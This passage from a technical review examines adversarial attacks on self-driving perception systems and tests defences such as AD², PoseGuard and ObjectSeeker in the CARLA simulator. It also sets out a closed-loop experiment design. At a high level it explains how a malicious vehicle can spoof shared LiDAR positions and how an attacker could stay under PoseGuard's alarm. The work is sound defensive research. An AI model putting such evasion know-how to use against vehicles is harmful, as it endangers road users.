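Three of the defences removed most of the error at close range, where it is most dangerous. Random changes to the image made distant vehicles appear much too close, which could cause needless braking. After adversarial training, the network also underestimated distances when the images contained only random noise, by an average of 43 metres for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away. Diffusion repair took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres.

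Replaying a video cannot show whether the car would have crashed, because the footage does not change in response to the car's decisions. In real driving, a car that overestimates the gap ahead may speed up, and the next frame then shows a closer vehicle. The stop-sign test was even less like driving because it used still images. In that test, a simple one-step attack reduced the YOLOv8 detector's recall to 61%, and diffusion repair raised it to 94%.

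### Alarms without a response

Sahu and colleagues attacked two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which plan the car's path directly from camera and LiDAR data. They simulated sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the image, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and faint perturbations that create ghost objects. The car drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator.

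The result was a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and each red light run by 0.7. Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1. The car had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route.

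The AD² alarm compares the views from three cameras with each other and with the previous frame. On 4,450 recorded samples from a route not used in training, it recognised every attack and raised no false alarms. However, Sahu and colleagues had trained it on the same three attacks and assumed the attacker did not know about it. With no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but they leave this to future work.

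Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the car's planned actions. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller with Interfuser's smaller losses under attack, but the two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Interfuser's caution also led to so many needless stops that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. A defended detector that often reports false obstacles could cause the same problem.

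Zhang and colleagues studied cars that send each other processed LiDAR data. A malicious car alters its data so that a nearby vehicle appears up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. The tracker and path-prediction software then turn these small shifts into a large error.

The tests used 22 CARLA scenarios, with a simulated car that ran its own detection, tracking, prediction and speed control. In 12 scenarios, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to move into the car's path. The car braked needlessly in nine of them, and the attack slowed it by 11.7 km/h on average. In the other ten, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the car's path. The car braked late in four of these, and in the worst case it was still driving at 22 km/h 0.1 seconds before a collision.

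Zhang and colleagues' defence, PoseGuard, first selects objects that could affect the car's path. If the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree about an object, PoseGuard compares the data from each car for that part of the scene. It raised an alarm in all 22 runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 87%. This count also does not show whether each alarm came early enough for the car to brake. Zhang and colleagues leave the car's response to an alarm to future work. The car could ignore the other cars' data, but it would then miss objects that only they can see.

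An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could probably avoid most of its alarms by not amplifying the altered data. The attack works best when the malicious car amplifies this data two- or threefold, but amplification also makes the data easy to recognise. In single-frame tests on simulated data, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of attacks without amplification, and 42% to 68% of those attacks still moved the box close to its target. The closed-loop runs used only the amplified attack. Zhang and colleagues say that PoseGuard is not a guaranteed fix.

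PoseGuard's alarm threshold allows false alarms in 5% of clean cases. Checking one object per frame at 20 frames a second would therefore produce one false alarm a second. The earlier steps should remove many of these cases, but the closed-loop results do not include a false alarm rate for clean drives.

### How repeatable a simulated drive is

CARLA can produce different results from the same starting conditions. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same random seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine no longer produced the same motion.

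This suggests that whether a first collision occurs is more repeatable than the whole-route score, though it may still vary in heavy traffic. Sahu and colleagues point out that a slight change in the car's steering or speed can alter how the surrounding vehicles behave and therefore change the rest of the drive.

The driving scores in *AD²* appear to come from single runs. A score of 36, for example, is what a car gets for completing the route with two vehicle collisions (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). Some results are hard to explain as effects of the attack. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 when the attack hit every frame, 100 when it hit every fourth frame and 21.6 when it hit every eleventh. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack and 100 under three of the interference settings. Eleven collisions are unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 21.6 to 60 in a single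 run would be very weak evidence that a defence works.

An agent can also get a higher driving score by crashing than by stopping. Bulat and colleagues placed two parked cars so that they narrowed or closed the road. Where the gap was too narrow to drive through, the agents that always stopped averaged 38 to 41. SimLingo, which hit the parked cars every time, averaged 52 because it completed more of the route. A defence that made a car stop correctly could therefore lower its score.

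Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages how often the agent gets through cleanly when it can and how often it stops when it must. An agent that always stops scores 0.5. The same idea suits tests of defences, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame would prevent collisions but make the car useless.

Simulated scenes can be faulty too. Of 23 roadside objects that Bulat and colleagues considered, seven passed every check before the simulation started and then tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road. If a detector missed a pedestrian model that had fallen over, the miss could look like a successful hiding attack, so researchers would have to check each scene after loading it.

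### Simulated time and simulated images

Sahu et al. and Zhang et al. both ran CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulation waits for the driving software to respond. This is convenient for research, but it hides the effect of computing time on driving. ObjectSeeker could spend 1.2 seconds on a frame, and the simulated car would not move during that time.

A fair test can still use synchronous mode if it adds the delay back. The simulator would hold back each set of predicted boxes until the simulated clock has advanced by the computing time measured on a car's hardware. At 20 steps a second, a delay of 1.2 seconds is 24 steps. The detector would also have to skip the frames that arrive while it is busy.

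Rendered images are a harder problem, because neither a defence's success in CARLA nor its certified recall there may carry over to real sensors. In tests on logged driving scenarios with the same type of perception model, PoseGuard caught 80% of attacks on simulated data but only 49% on data from real vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used weaker amplification on the real data, which explains part of this difference, so the difference does not measure the effect of simulation alone.

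Researchers could use real images by extending the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, which transferred detection rates from filmed signs to a simulator. They could run each defence on similar footage and feed the simulated car the boxes predicted at the matching distance from the sign. They should replay whole sequences, including each box's position errors, instead of dropping detections at random.

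### An experiment that would settle the question

Pham Cong and colleagues provide a useful template for closed-loop tests. They ran 155 CARLA routes that require braking, each with three seeds, and counted missed braking, needless hard braking and preventable collisions. A route-following program steered, so the systems they compared differed only in perception.

In their experiments, preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs with DGSP and in 1.1% when the detector processed the whole image at DGSP's higher resolution, or about two and five collisions in 465 runs. These counts are too small to distinguish two defences, so a test of defences needs attacks that often make an undefended car crash. Even without an attack, the car with whole-image processing braked hard unnecessarily about four times per run. The test must therefore also include the undefended car on the same routes without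 attacks, to measure how much unnecessary braking a defence adds.

The tracker, planner and brakes should be the same in every run, with only the detector and its delay changing:

| Detector | Delay | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO | Measured | How often the attack succeeds |
| ObjectSeeker | None | The benefit of its extra boxes |
| ObjectSeeker | Measured | How much of that benefit survives the delay |
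| NutNet or another empirical defence | Measured | Whether a defence without a proof does as well |

Each detector would be tested on a stop sign, a standing pedestrian and a pedestrian stepping into the road, with the car approaching at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The main outcomes would be stop-line violations, collisions, speed at impact and needless hard braking per kilometre. Each scene would also need a version without the sign or pedestrian, in which the car should keep driving.

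The attacks should include a patch designed against the undefended detector and one designed against the defence in use. For ObjectSeeker, the second patch has to fool the detector on the masked copies as well as the original image, at the distances where the car must detect the object. Another patch should be designed to create false pedestrians, since ObjectSeeker has no guarantee against them. A plain sticker of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the object.

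In a simulator, researchers can compute ObjectSeeker's certificates for the drive itself. Unlike a car on the road, the simulator has the object's true bounding box and the patch size, and it can render each frame again without the patch. Researchers could then compare the certified frames in each run with what the car did.

If the car hits a pedestrian despite having enough consecutive certified frames to start a track before it came within braking distance, the cause must be the delay, a badly placed box or a later stage such as the tracker. If the car stops safely in most runs with few certified frames, certified recall understates the protection. Either result would be better evidence about the value of certificates than a collision rate alone.

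The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If a car has no violations in 59 runs, its true violation rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 50% to 30%, researchers need about 93 runs per detector. About 300 runs per setting would therefore be enough for both purposes. Researchers should vary the lighting, the background and the pedestrian's appearance between runs, because repeating one scene 300 times would establish the rate only for that scene.

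This is practical for ObjectSeeker. A ten-second approach at 20 frames a second has 200 frames, which take about four minutes to process at 1.2 seconds each. Three hundred runs of one combination of scene and speed would take 20 hours on one GPU. All nine combinations would take about a week for each attack, not counting the time to design the patches. Median smoothing, at 20 seconds per frame, would take two weeks for a single combination.

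Simulation could then help choose which cases to repeat on a closed track, with printed patches and a soft pedestrian dummy. The most useful would be those in which ObjectSeeker prevented a collision despite its measured delay.
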